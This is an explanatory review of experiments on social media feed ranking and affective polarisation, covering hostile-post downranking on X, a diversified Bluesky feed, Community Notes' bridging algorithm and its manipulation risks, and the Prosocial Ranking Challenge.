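The researchers ran two experiments at the same time in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign. In total, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed the ten-day study. The researchers left their feeds unchanged for the first three days as a baseline. For the next seven days, one experiment moved AAPA posts lower in the feeds of half of its 727 participants. The other added roughly one AAPA post for every 30 posts in the feeds of half of its 529 participants. The researchers took the extra posts from other participants' feeds and chose ones that matched the reader's politics.

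Participants rated their warmth towards the other party on the feeling thermometer the day after the experiment ended. During the experiment, the extension also occasionally placed a one-question survey in the feed, about either the other party or emotions, with answers on a scale from 0 to 100. The published version reports a main effect of two points in each direction. The table shows the draft's more detailed estimates of the effects relative to people whose feeds did not change, with 95% intervals.

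| | AAPA posts moved down | AAPA posts added |
|---|---|---|
| AAPA posts seen | 91% fewer | 23% more |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth, asked in the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

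Each of the two day-after intervals only just excludes zero, so neither result would be very convincing alone. But if AAPA posts had no effect, the chance of two separate experiments both giving results this large in the predicted directions would be about one in 3,000. Together, the results are some of the best evidence that the content of a feed can change how people feel about the other party.

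It may also help explain why switching to a chronological feed did not detectably change affective polarisation on Facebook. That switch removed uncivil posts amounting to only about one in seventy of all posts in the feed, while moving AAPA posts down took away almost one in ten and left the rest of the feed in its original order. The two studies defined hostile content differently, but the X experiment was a more direct test of the effect of reducing it.

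Adding posts changed feelings about as much as removing them did, although it affected only about one post in forty. Perhaps each added post had a stronger effect because it came from the reader's own side, while the posts moved down included attacks on that side. But the intervals are wide enough that the true effects could differ a lot in size, so this comparison is weak evidence.

In the data released with the published version, the final survey has a thermometer question about the other party but none about the participant's own. The experiment therefore shows that people warmed to the other party, but it doesn't show whether the gap between the two ratings narrowed, because they may have warmed just as much to their own.

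The researchers detected no difference between the parties. This is encouraging for social media companies worried about favouring one party, but only 425 participants were Republicans, about a hundred in each of the four groups, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

### How long the effects last

The effects on anger and sadness appeared only in surveys shown in the feed. In the final survey, participants' reports of their emotions over the previous week did not differ significantly between groups. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that the emotional effects were probably short-lived.

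The timing of the questions supports this. In the experiment that moved posts down, the extension put the survey next to where an AAPA post had been. People with unchanged feeds therefore often answered just after reading something hostile, while the others had not just seen that post, so the in-feed figures partly measure an immediate reaction to one post. However, the final survey asked how often people had felt each emotion, on a five-point scale from "never" to "all the time". This scale is cruder than a rating out of 100 and could have missed a small lasting effect.

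Warmth towards the other party was still different the next day. Nobody asked participants again after that, so the effect might have disappeared within a week, or grown if the new ranking had continued. The draft equates the size of the two effects with 3 and 3.6 years of the rise in American affective polarisation, but this doesn't show how long they last.

Participants knew that the researchers would alter their feeds, but not in which direction. Some might have guessed the direction and given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. This seems unlikely to explain much of the result, since 74% said afterwards that they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

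### The effect on time spent

The draft found no significant change in visits, time spent, likes or reposts. But in the published study, people who saw fewer AAPA posts spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes, according to The Decoder's article *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. However, someone who reads fewer posts may give fewer likes in total while liking a larger share of what they read.

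Ranking hostile posts lower may slightly reduce the time people spend on a platform. In an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, hiding toxic text reduced time on Facebook by 9%. A company that sells adverts might resist even a small loss, but it could choose a milder version that moves only the most hostile posts.

Chenyan Jia, who worked on both the laboratory study and the X experiment, told Northeastern University that the researchers "didn't remove anything" because of possible concerns about censorship. Anyone who scrolled far enough could still find the posts. But people saw 91% fewer of them, so for most users moving a post down was close to hiding it. Measuring warmth towards the other party cannot show whether this also hides fair criticism.

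### Lowering accounts that post too much

A small number of accounts produce a disproportionate share of toxic posts, so a platform could also limit how much of the feed those accounts occupy. William Brady of Northwestern University and ten colleagues tested this on Bluesky in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, which *Nature* published in May 2026. It is a registered report, so the journal's referees reviewed the plan before the experiment began. This makes it harder for researchers to leave out predictions that fail, and several of this study's predictions failed.

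Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds, so the researchers could control the whole ranking instead of rearranging a company's. They recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans who already used Bluesky and randomly gave each of them one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. The first feed was chronological. The second was engagement-based, showing popular posts similar to ones the user had liked. The researchers called the third "diversified extremity".

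The diversified feed chose from the same kind of popular posts but changed the scores of political ones:

score = α × probability that the post is toxic + β × probability that it is constructive + γ × (1 if the author is a "super poster", otherwise 0)

The weights α, β and γ set how much each part counts. The first two probabilities came from Perspective, Google's software for rating comments. Toxic posts and posts by super posters moved down, while constructive posts moved up. Non-political posts were scored only on how likely the user was to engage with them.

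A super poster was anyone who had posted more than five times in 24 hours, which put them in roughly the most active 1% of accounts. The count restarted every day, so an account that posted five insults daily would never incur this penalty, but a journalist who posted throughout a televised debate would. Despite its name, the feed measured how much authors posted rather than how extreme their opinions were, on the assumption that people who try to dominate a conversation tend to be more extreme.

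Small differences in weight can noticeably change a ranking. In a pilot without the super-poster penalty, the researchers multiplied the natural logarithm of each post's likes by a number between 0.965, for a purely toxic post, and 1.02, for a purely constructive one. Under this formula, a purely constructive post with about 690 likes ties with a purely toxic one with 1,000. The formula reduced the toxic share of the top 250 posts from 4.3%, when ranked by likes alone, to 2.8%, a difference of only about four posts. The toxic share was then almost the same as in Bluesky posts generally (2.9%).

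### What the three feeds showed people

The engagement-based feed amplified hostile and emotional content, as the researchers had predicted. *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, a Northwestern University news article about the study, reports that the engagement-based feed showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. The diversified feed consistently showed people less toxicity and outrage than the engagement-based one.

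The chronological feed, however, came closest to the mix of posts that people were writing on Bluesky. The diversified feed still contained a larger share of moral, emotional and "us and them" content than that mix, though a smaller share than the engagement-based feed. A platform that only wanted to stop over-representing such content could therefore sort posts by time. The diversified feed makes more sense for a company that wants to keep recommending popular posts.

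Most of the amplification came from accounts that participants did not follow. At its highest, the toxic share was 15.8% among posts from these accounts, compared with 10.0% among posts from accounts they did follow. Another possible remedy, then, is to apply a stricter standard to posts the platform recommends than to posts from accounts the user has chosen.

The diversified feed promoted constructive posts but ended up with slightly fewer of them than the engagement-based feed. The researchers offer two explanations. First, the engagement-based feed favoured moral outrage, and about 10% of the posts that Perspective rated as constructive also expressed it, typically in an indignant sentence attached to a reasoned argument. Second, super posters in these feeds wrote more constructive posts than other authors, as well as more toxic ones, so penalising frequent posting removed some of both.

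After the election, participants with the calmer, diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement-based feed, and the number of times they logged in each week was not detectably different. But the researchers had asked everyone to log in twice a day and monitored whether they did, so the experiment is a poor test of whether people would gradually stop using a feed they found dull.

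### What people thought others believed

The researchers were mainly interested in *misperceived norms*, mistaken ideas about what other people do or approve of. If a few loud accounts fill a feed, readers may conclude that hostility is common and acceptable, and then join in. The researchers expected the engagement-based feed to make such mistakes worse and the diversified feed to correct them.

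Before the election, people with the chronological feed overestimated the share of toxic political content on Bluesky by about 33 percentage points. Some of this error may arise because the true share was measured by software, and people may count more content as toxic than the software did.

People with the engagement-based feed saw more toxic posts than those with the chronological feed, but their estimates were about 4 points lower and so slightly closer to the truth. This difference was no longer significant after the election. The diversified feed did not lower the estimates any further, even among participants whose feeds had the largest drop in hostile and emotional content.

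The engagement-based feed also made people think that others find toxic political posts less acceptable. Their estimates of how appropriate others would consider such posts were about 5 points lower than those of people with the chronological feed, on a scale from −50 (very inappropriate) to 50 (very appropriate). The researchers had expected the estimates to be higher.

| Feed | Error in judging how acceptable others find toxic posts, before the election |
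|---|---|
| Chronological | about 2 points too permissive |
| Engagement-based | about 3 points too strict |
| Diversified | close to zero |

Here the diversified feed worked as its designers hoped, although the errors it corrected were small. The study's detailed results show that users with the engagement-based feed thought others disapproved of toxic posts more than they really did. These users also judged such posts more harshly themselves. Perhaps seeing more insults makes people readier to condemn them and to assume that everyone else does too, but the experiment did not test this. Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying that these users underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts, which contradicts the detailed results.

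As expected, people with the engagement-based feed thought that others on the network disliked the opposing party more, especially after the election. The researchers measured people's own dislike of the opposing party only as an exploratory outcome. The feeds had no detectable effect on how extreme people's views were on six policy issues, including abortion and gun control.

The predictions about behaviour were also mostly wrong. The researchers expected the engagement-based feed to increase engagement with hostile posts and the diversified feed to reduce it. In one analysis, people with the engagement-based feed engaged slightly more with posts about social groups, but less with toxic posts, than people with the chronological feed. The diversified feed made no clear difference. People engaged with toxic posts so rarely that the estimates are imprecise.

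There are other reasons to be cautious about generalising. Bluesky's users lean left, so participants saw an unusual mix of political posts. Activity on Bluesky also rose more than tenfold between August and December 2024, and people who joined after the start of September posted somewhat more moral outrage. The three feeds can still be compared fairly because everyone used them at the same time, but the results after the election partly reflect a change in who was posting. The researchers also filtered out hate speech before building any of the feeds, so even the engagement-based feed was probably milder than an unfiltered one.

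### What each method has to know

Moving AAPA posts down requires a language model to judge every political post, but no information about who wrote it. The diversified feed requires judgements about tone, which take less computation, and a count of each author's recent posts.

| | AAPA ranking on X | Diversified feed on Bluesky |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs to know about a post | Whether it is political, and which of eight kinds of hostility it expresses | Whether it is political, and how toxic and constructive it sounds |
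| What it needs to know about the author | Nothing | Number of posts in the past 24 hours |
| Hostile posts it may miss | A brief call for violence that expresses fewer than four kinds | A polite attack by someone who posts rarely |
| Harmless posts it may move down | A news report that quotes a hostile speech at length | Good commentary by someone who posts often, or a friendly post full of swearing |

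Perspective can label harmless swearing as toxic, as it did with a post that swore while celebrating improvements to a piece of design software. The diversified feed penalised toxicity only in political posts, so it would not have moved that post down, but it could have moved down an equally cheerful post that swore about an election result. The AAPA classifier should handle both cases better because it detects particular attitudes rather than rudeness. It would also be more likely to catch a polite argument that the other side should lose its right to vote.

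Counting posts is more transparent than either kind of classifier. Anyone can check whether an account has posted six times today, and the rule is the same for both parties. It is also the closest thing to a real trial of the plan by Theologis and colleagues, whose simulations made people with extreme opinions post less. Their algorithm needed everyone's opinions as input, while the Bluesky feed used frequent posting as a rough substitute. However, the rule treats an expert who posts often the same as a bully who does, until the toxicity score separates them.

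The Bluesky experiment did not isolate the effect of the author penalty. Its diversified feed penalised toxic posts, promoted constructive ones and ranked super posters lower all at once, and no group had a feed with only one of these changes. A trial with a separate group for each change would show whether penalising authors for posting often reduces hostility enough to justify the good commentary it loses.

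Authors could also learn to get round either method. Someone could spread twenty posts a day over four accounts, or rewrite a rant to express three kinds of hostility instead of four. Neither experiment could detect this, because authors had no reason to write differently for a few hundred participants.

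## Ranking up what people on both sides approve

One proposal, *bridging-based ranking*, is to move up posts that win approval from people who usually disagree. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) argue that ranking by engagement rewards people for being divisive, and that platforms could instead reward them for building understanding and trust across a divide. This doesn't require anyone to change sides. A landlord and a tenant can both think a post about rent control is fair and still vote differently on the policy.

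### Counting approval or judging the wording

The most direct way to find such posts is to look at who approves of them. A platform can work out from past reactions which groups of users usually disagree, then rank the posts that both groups like higher. Polis, a program that Taiwan's government has used for public consultations, similarly sorts participants into two to five groups by how they vote on each other's comments, and shows how much support each comment has in each group. Ovadya and Thorburn add that leaked documents mention Facebook experiments with signals of this kind.

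The alternative is to have a classifier judge a post's wording. The Bluesky experiment did this when it moved up political posts that Google's Perspective software rated as constructive. A classifier can score a post before anyone has reacted to it, whereas counting approval requires plenty of reactions from both sides. But using a classifier relies on a guess that constructive wording will bring people together and, unlike counting approval, works only in languages the classifier can process.

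Ovadya and Thorburn distinguish both methods from simply showing people more posts from the other side, which they doubt would improve relations.

### How Community Notes scores a note

The best-known use of bridging is Community Notes on X, which Twitter launched in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes to add context to posts they consider misleading. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone if enough volunteers with different points of view find it helpful. It publishes the code and the data so that anyone can check the results.

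At first Twitter used a simple vote, in which a note needed 84% of its ratings to be helpful. In February 2022 it switched to the algorithm that Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe. It treats every rating as a sum of four parts:

predicted rating = general level + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The general level reflects how readily people call notes helpful overall, and leniency accounts for raters who approve of almost everything. The viewpoints are positive or negative numbers. The algorithm is given no information about anyone's politics and infers the viewpoints from the ratings, giving similar numbers to people who rate the same notes alike. The product of a rater's viewpoint and a note's viewpoint raises the predicted rating if their signs match and lowers it if they differ. The algorithm searches for the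 numbers that best reproduce all the ratings, then uses only the helpfulness term as the note's score.

Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have a viewpoint of −1. For simplicity, set the general level and everyone's leniency to zero.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval among the 80 | 90% | 60% |
| Approval among the 20 | 10% | 60% |
| Plain average | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.40 | 0 |
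| Note's helpfulness | 0.50 | 0.60 |

For note A, helpfulness plus viewpoint must equal 0.9, and helpfulness minus viewpoint must equal 0.1. Adding the two equations gives 1 for twice the helpfulness, so helpfulness is 0.50. For note B, both equations equal 0.6, so helpfulness is 0.60 and viewpoint is zero. Note A has the higher plain average because the larger side outvotes the smaller one, but note B has the higher helpfulness. In this example helpfulness is the midpoint between the two sides' approval rates, so it would be the same if the larger side had 8,000 raters.

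A note can still score well on the midpoint when its approval is lopsided. One with 95% approval on one side and 25% on the other would also score 0.60. X therefore applies further checks. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them requires at least four helpful ratings from each side. Note A would fail this check because it has only two from the smaller side.

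### Why a good note can wait for days

X shows a note once its helpfulness reaches 0.40. The scores in the example can't be compared with this threshold, because the real algorithm attributes part of each rating to the general level and the rater's leniency. It also penalises large numbers, five times more heavily for helpfulness than for viewpoints, so it attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can. A note therefore gets a high score only if people with varied viewpoints like it.

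The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that it has the same effect as adding about nine ratings of zero to every note. A note whose ratings average 0.45, after subtracting everything except helpfulness, scores 0.24 with 10 ratings and needs 72 to reach 0.40. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that had failed only this test. A third would pass if they received enough further ratings like the ones they already had. Many never get those ratings, because raters soon move on to newer posts.

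In November 2025, X added a second scoring method that can publish notes with fewer ratings. A public comment to the Oversight Board (2025) attributes the change to criticism that notes appeared too slowly.

### What the notes achieve

Wojcik and colleagues tested the algorithm in surveys of Twitter users. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by the bridging method were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. Notes chosen by the old vote reduced agreement by 22%. Republicans in particular found the bridging method's notes more helpful. But the researchers had used this survey to choose between several algorithms, which tends to exaggerate the effect of the one chosen. In a new survey the following April, that algorithm's notes reduced agreement by 26%.

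Notes also make people less likely to spread a post. In an experiment on Twitter, users who could see a post's note were 25 to 34% less likely to like or retweet the post. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites later research by Slaughter and colleagues, who found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and by Chuai and colleagues, who found that notes reduced spread by 62% on average.

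Most notes never appear, however. Of 857,256 notes that people and AI programs wrote between November 2025 and August 2026, X showed 91,670, or 10.7%. Those it shows have arrived an average of 26 hours after the post. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, point out that half of a post's reposts happen within about six hours. Laprevotte cites estimates that about 80% of the engagement with a post usually happens before its note appears. If the note then halves the rest, it prevents only about a tenth of the total. This may explain why introducing Community Notes had a limited effect on engagement with misinformation across the platform, even though individual notes work well.

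In July 2026 Elon Musk announced that X would send users direct messages about updates to Community Notes. These messages might reach people who saw a post before it was corrected, but Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X will DM users about Community Notes updates* that X already appeared to have such a procedure.

### Notes written by AI, and notes on other platforms

Since September 2025 X has allowed AI programs to propose notes, which human contributors then rate. X's own program, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of the notes proposed in June 2026 and 52% of those shown. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at X, report that the daily number of notes shown rose by 86% in the first year of AI writing. They attribute the rise partly to AI writers, but X also introduced its second scoring method during that year, which may explain some of the growth.

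AI has helped most by increasing the supply of notes. Among posts with a published note, no human had proposed a note for 42%. But DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, observes that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the system. Human raters can still reject their notes. Even so, about half of published notes now come from X's software, although the system began as an alternative to corrections by the company.

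Meta, TikTok and YouTube have introduced similar systems, and Meta has ended its professional fact-checking programme in the United States. Laprevotte cites a March 2026 Oversight Board assessment that Meta publishes only 6% of proposed notes. Mantzarlis (2026) found in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* that, on Instagram, notes covered just 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. Meta began testing notes in Spanish-speaking Latin America in September 2026.

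### More than one kind of disagreement

The algorithm places everyone on a single line that roughly matches left and right. But two people on the left may disagree sharply about whether to believe a public health agency. If both find a note about vaccines helpful, the algorithm does not raise the note's score for having support from both sides of that disagreement.

In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) gave each person and note a second viewpoint number and fitted the model to 213 million ratings. They interpret this number as trust in institutions. On a comparable set of ratings, the model's error in predicting ratings it had not been fitted to fell by 6% when the second number was added, and adding a third made little further difference. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided left from right, X had shown 71.5% of those that divided people least on the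 second measure, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most.

X might still not show the missing notes if it added a second viewpoint. Their helpfulness scores stayed low in the larger model too, because many people really did dislike them. X would have to decide whether agreement between left and right is enough, or whether a note must also satisfy both people who trust institutions and people who don't. The second rule would be stricter than the present one and could leave even more posts without a note.

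The company's engineers, Selvam and colleagues, also warn that extra viewpoints might capture differences in taste, such as whether people like humour in a note. The algorithm would then reward agreement between people whose differences hardly matter. Andreou and Sirivianos have some evidence that this isn't true of the second viewpoint. They estimated a version of it from other topics, and this helped to predict how people rated notes about COVID and Ukraine, though they could not establish that it measured institutional trust.

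### Faking agreement

A group that wants to get a note approved needs to look as if its members disagree. Selvam and colleagues, from Stanford University and X, simulated how it could do this. Each fake account first rates about a hundred existing notes the way a left-wing, right-wing or moderate person would. Once the algorithm has placed the accounts at different points on the line, they all rate the same note as helpful.

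The researchers estimate that fewer than ten such ratings per note could push 7% of the lower-scoring half of notes over the threshold. The share rises to 10.7% if the accounts can take up more extreme viewpoints than they reached in the simulation. Manipulating one note would cost about $30, almost all of it for ten phone numbers. The researchers also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score. If an extreme left-winger dislikes a note that moderate left-wingers like, the algorithm may estimate that the note appeals more to people further right.

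These figures apply to the core algorithm without its safeguards. X also looks for accounts that coordinate their ratings. After this research, it began to calculate a separate score from the ratings of contributors it had asked to rate a note, and it now withholds the note if the two scores differ too much. If X asked a random 1% of contributors, an attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts to get the same number of them into the sample.

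Although the safeguard can stop a bad note from appearing, it can't restore a good one that a hostile group has voted down. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated group making up 5 to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes. Manipulation is also a practical concern, since Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* links to the site's investigation of a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes.

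### Silence and shared mistakes

The system shows the smallest share of notes on the subjects people argue about most. In Andreou and Sirivianos's data, X showed 27% of notes about scams, but under 7% of those about immigration or about Israel and Gaza. Notes in small languages can also go unshown because too few people rate them. X showed only 7.8% of notes in Greek, compared with 10.9% overall, but the gap closed when the researchers accounted for the number of ratings. More raters would help there, but a note about Gaza may get thousands of ratings without the raters agreeing.

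Wojcik and colleagues chose to leave some posts without a note rather than risk showing bad notes. But readers who see no note can't tell whether contributors found nothing wrong or failed to agree. Andreou and Sirivianos cite an experiment in which putting warnings on some false headlines made false headlines without a warning seem more accurate.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note if its ratings are at least as strong as those of five notes X has already published, judging support and opposition on each side separately. Applied to past data, this rule would have added 35,945 notes. When X asked contributors to rate notes at random, 86% of their ratings of these added notes were "helpful", about the same as for notes that only X's method had published (87%) but lower than for all of X's published notes (91%).

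The rule would also change who can manipulate the system. In Laprevotte's simulations, a single established account could suppress 24% of the notes it targeted under the present system, and 6% with the rule added. But five accounts working together could get 18% of their chosen notes published with the rule, compared with 4% without it.

Agreement between opponents also doesn't guarantee truth, because both sides can share a mistake or a prejudice. Miller and colleagues cite a reassuring check that found 97% of notes entirely accurate, but it covered only notes about COVID vaccines. The surveys by Wojcik and colleagues are weaker evidence of accuracy, because they counted a note as informative if it made people less likely to agree with the tweet. A persuasive but false note on a true tweet would also have counted as informative. Meta's notes appeared on politicians' posts during the 2026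 midterm elections, but not all of them were fact checks, according to *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026).

### From notes to a whole feed

Ranking a feed differs from choosing which notes to publish. Contributors answer a specific question about whether a note helps, and X can leave nine out of ten notes unpublished. A feed has to be filled, and its algorithm would have to rely on likes, which people give for many reasons. If 90% of both sides like a cat video and 60% of both sides like a thoughtful post about taxes, the video would rank well above the post. The feed might become friendlier only because politics had disappeared from it. A platform could avoid this by comparing political posts only with each other, but people might still learn to win approval from both sides by attacking an unpopular third group.

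The studies of notes also measured what people believed, shared and found helpful, none of which is affective polarisation. Someone may stop sharing a false story about the other party and still dislike its supporters as much as before.

The closest thing to evidence about hostility is a study by Bertani and colleagues, which compared how Community Notes contributors rated each other's notes in the months before and after the switch to bridging in 2022. Contributors split less neatly into two opposing camps afterwards (a score for this fell from 0.74 to 0.65), but the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. One harmless explanation the researchers suggest for the rise is that new contributors must earn the right to write notes by rating well, and it is easier to spot a flaw in a bad note than to check every source in a good one. The study had no comparison group,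 and Community Notes was growing at the time, so the new algorithm may not have caused either change. Still, the results show that people can become less divided into camps without becoming kinder to each other.

A platform that wanted to use bridging to reduce hostility would need to measure hostility directly. Ovadya and Thorburn describe a proposal to put feeling-thermometer questions in the feed and link the answers to the posts people have just seen. That might not be enough, because one treatment they cite reduced animosity towards the other party but increased support for political violence. A more convincing test is to change people's whole feeds for months and survey them on several outcomes, as Stray and colleagues have since done with rankings that included bridging.

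## A six-month test of five alternative rankings

Most experiments on feeds test one change on one platform, which makes it hard to compare different kinds of ranking. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, published in March 2026, Stray and colleagues tested five rankings at once on Facebook, X and Reddit. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, with 9,386 Americans who used at least one of the three platforms on a computer. About two in seven kept the platforms' own rankings as a control group, and each of the others got one of the five new rankings.

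### How the researchers chose the rankings

The researchers held an open contest, inspired by the megastudy in which Voelkel and colleagues compared 25 treatments. Teams submitted working programs to a panel of academics. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the judges looked for a plausible theory of how the new feed would affect people, a change that seemed desirable, and software that was fast enough. Entries also could not make the feed so unpleasant that people would quit the experiment, which ruled out the most drastic ideas.

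The Prosocial Ranking Challenge received 21 entries, and the judges picked eight finalists. One finalist that the researchers did not test would have warned users against scrolling further when it ran out of good posts. The experiment tested three contest entries and two rankings that Stray and colleagues added, based on new classifiers in Google's Perspective software. Jigsaw, the Google unit that makes Perspective, helped pay for testing these two.

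### What each ranking changed

As in the AAPA experiment on X, a browser extension altered the first few dozen posts in each feed, and the control group had the same short delay. Everyone kept their normal feed for at least two weeks after joining so the researchers could record their usual habits.

*Uprank Bridging* sorted posts and comments by the average of six Perspective scores, for reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. It moved a typical item by about 30% of the length of the list, or 15 places in a list of 50.

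*Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* (Downrank Toxic for short) used the same average but subtracted two penalties:

score = constructive average − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

Here "persuasion" covers fearmongering, stereotyping and outrage, while "toxicity" covers rudeness, insults, threats and attacks on people's identity. Suppose a calm post about a new tax has a constructive average of 0.5 and no penalties, while a better-argued post that calls the tax's opponents idiots has an average of 0.6 and a toxicity score of 0.4. Uprank Bridging puts the insulting post first, but Downrank Toxic cuts that post's score to 0.4 and puts the calm post first. The researchers left out Perspective's profanity score because it flagged too many constructive posts.

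*Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the posts in a feed with posts that defy assumptions about the parties. A language model, GPT-4o, searched for these posts using examples such as Texas producing more solar energy than California, or a Democratic politician rejecting reparations for African Americans. The ranking also included posts that a participant would probably disagree with from sources they usually agreed with, and posts they would probably agree with from sources they usually disagreed with. It alternated between liberal and conservative posts and filtered out outrage, conspiracy theories and strongly partisan material.

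*Diverse Approval* replaced every post about political or social issues with one that supporters of both parties were likely to value. The team used a smaller language model, GPT-4o-mini, to estimate on a scale from 1 to 5 how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post. A post qualified if it scored at least 3 for both. The team did not systematically check these estimates.

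*Add News* added posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of what a participant saw in a day, and removed nothing. A quarter of the available news posts came from left-leaning outlets, a quarter from right-leaning ones and half from moderate ones. The algorithm picked the posts most similar to what each participant already saw, so one person's selection could still lean to one side. Its designers mainly hoped to increase people's knowledge of the news.

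Unlike Community Notes, none of the five rankings counted real approval from people who usually disagree. The experiment therefore tested ranking by constructive wording, balanced content and a language model's guesses about approval, but not the original form of bridging-based ranking on a whole feed.

### A small fall in affective polarisation

Participants answered surveys when they joined, in the week before the November election, and shortly before the January inauguration. The index of affective polarisation combined the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people were having friends from each party. On average, the five rankings lowered the index by 0.027 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.003 to 0.05.

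The thermometer gap between the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, less than 4% of the average gap of about 40. On its own, this result is just short of statistical significance, because its confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.0 degrees to a rise of 0.1.

People seem to have become slightly warmer towards the other party (by 0.025 SD) and slightly cooler towards their own (by 0.028 SD), although either change could be due to chance. Stray and colleagues equate the 1.5 degrees with about two and a half years of the long-term rise in American affective polarisation. But that rise came almost entirely from people cooling towards the other party. If about half of the 1.5 degrees came from people cooling towards their own party, the rankings reversed only about 15 months of growth in hostility.

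The table gives the separate estimates for each ranking. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level, before any correction for the number of tests.

| Ranking | Affective polarisation (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
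| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |

Only Add News and Downrank Toxic lowered polarisation significantly on their own, but this doesn't show that they work better than the other three. The researchers had planned for about 1,500 people per ranking, enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.1 SD, and the largest effect they found was less than half that. Chance could easily account for the difference of 0.033 SD between Add News and Diverse Approval. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* acknowledges that there was too little data to tell the rankings apart. For the same reason, the experiment can't show that penalising outrage reduces polarisation more than promoting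 compassion does, though the results for the two Perspective rankings suggest it might.

### Trust, violence and people's experience of the platforms

Participants with the new rankings also became slightly more likely to say that most people can be trusted, by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. This fits with warmer feelings towards the other party, but trust was a secondary outcome measured with one question.

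Support for partisan violence rose by an estimated 0.020 SD, which could be chance, and the interval around that estimate rules out a fall of more than about 0.015 SD. The researchers also detected no change in empathy with the other party, well-being, or beliefs about how far the other party's supporters approve of violence. This is further evidence that reducing dislike of the other party does not necessarily change attitudes to violence.

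Knowledge of the news did not improve either, even with Add News. Across all five rankings, Republicans' scores on the news quiz fell by 0.15 SD, while Democrats' scores did not clearly change. With so many outcomes and subgroups to compare, this surprising result may well be due to chance, but it is worth checking before any platform adopts these rankings.

The rankings made people's reported experience of the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 SD. The survey asked whether people had recently learnt something useful, felt a meaningful connection, seen something that affected them negatively or come across content they considered bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of the decline, which was larger among Democrats (0.050 SD) than Republicans (0.015 SD). Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be depressing, that people may dislike having their assumptions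 contradicted, and that posts from unfamiliar accounts may have displaced ones they cared about. The team couldn't test the rankings on users and improve them beforehand, so a company that did might be able to avoid some of the decline.

### Less time on Facebook, more on X

Stray and colleagues report that the rankings reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day (about 7%) and on Reddit by 0.20 minutes (about 11%), but increased time on X by 0.32 minutes (about 11%). The researchers don't know why the platforms differed. They conclude that a company's existing ranking may not be the best even for its own business.

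However, these figures probably don't describe all five rankings. They are almost identical to the estimates for the two Perspective rankings combined. This is probably because the statistical model compares people only with others at the same stage of the experiment on the same date. The researchers gave most of the control group a start date in early September, when the Perspective rankings began. The three contest entries began in October, so the model had almost nobody to compare their users with. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives an increase on X of only about 0.13 minutes a day, because Diverse Approval reduced time there by half a minute.

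The team had planned to judge time spent mainly by the total across the three platforms. This fell by 0.19 minutes a day, or about 2%, which is not significant at the 5% level. The title's claim that the rankings do not sacrifice engagement is therefore roughly right for the total, but the increase on X is weak evidence that a company would profit from using them. The extension also recorded only time on a computer, and some people may have switched to their phones.

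### How far to trust the result

*Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, the plan that Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2024) registered for the team, lists ten main outcomes and mentions no correction for testing so many. Even if the rankings had no effect, ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. A strict correction would lower the threshold from 5% to 0.5%. The decline in people's experience would still meet that threshold, but the fall in polarisation, with a p-value of about 2%, would not.

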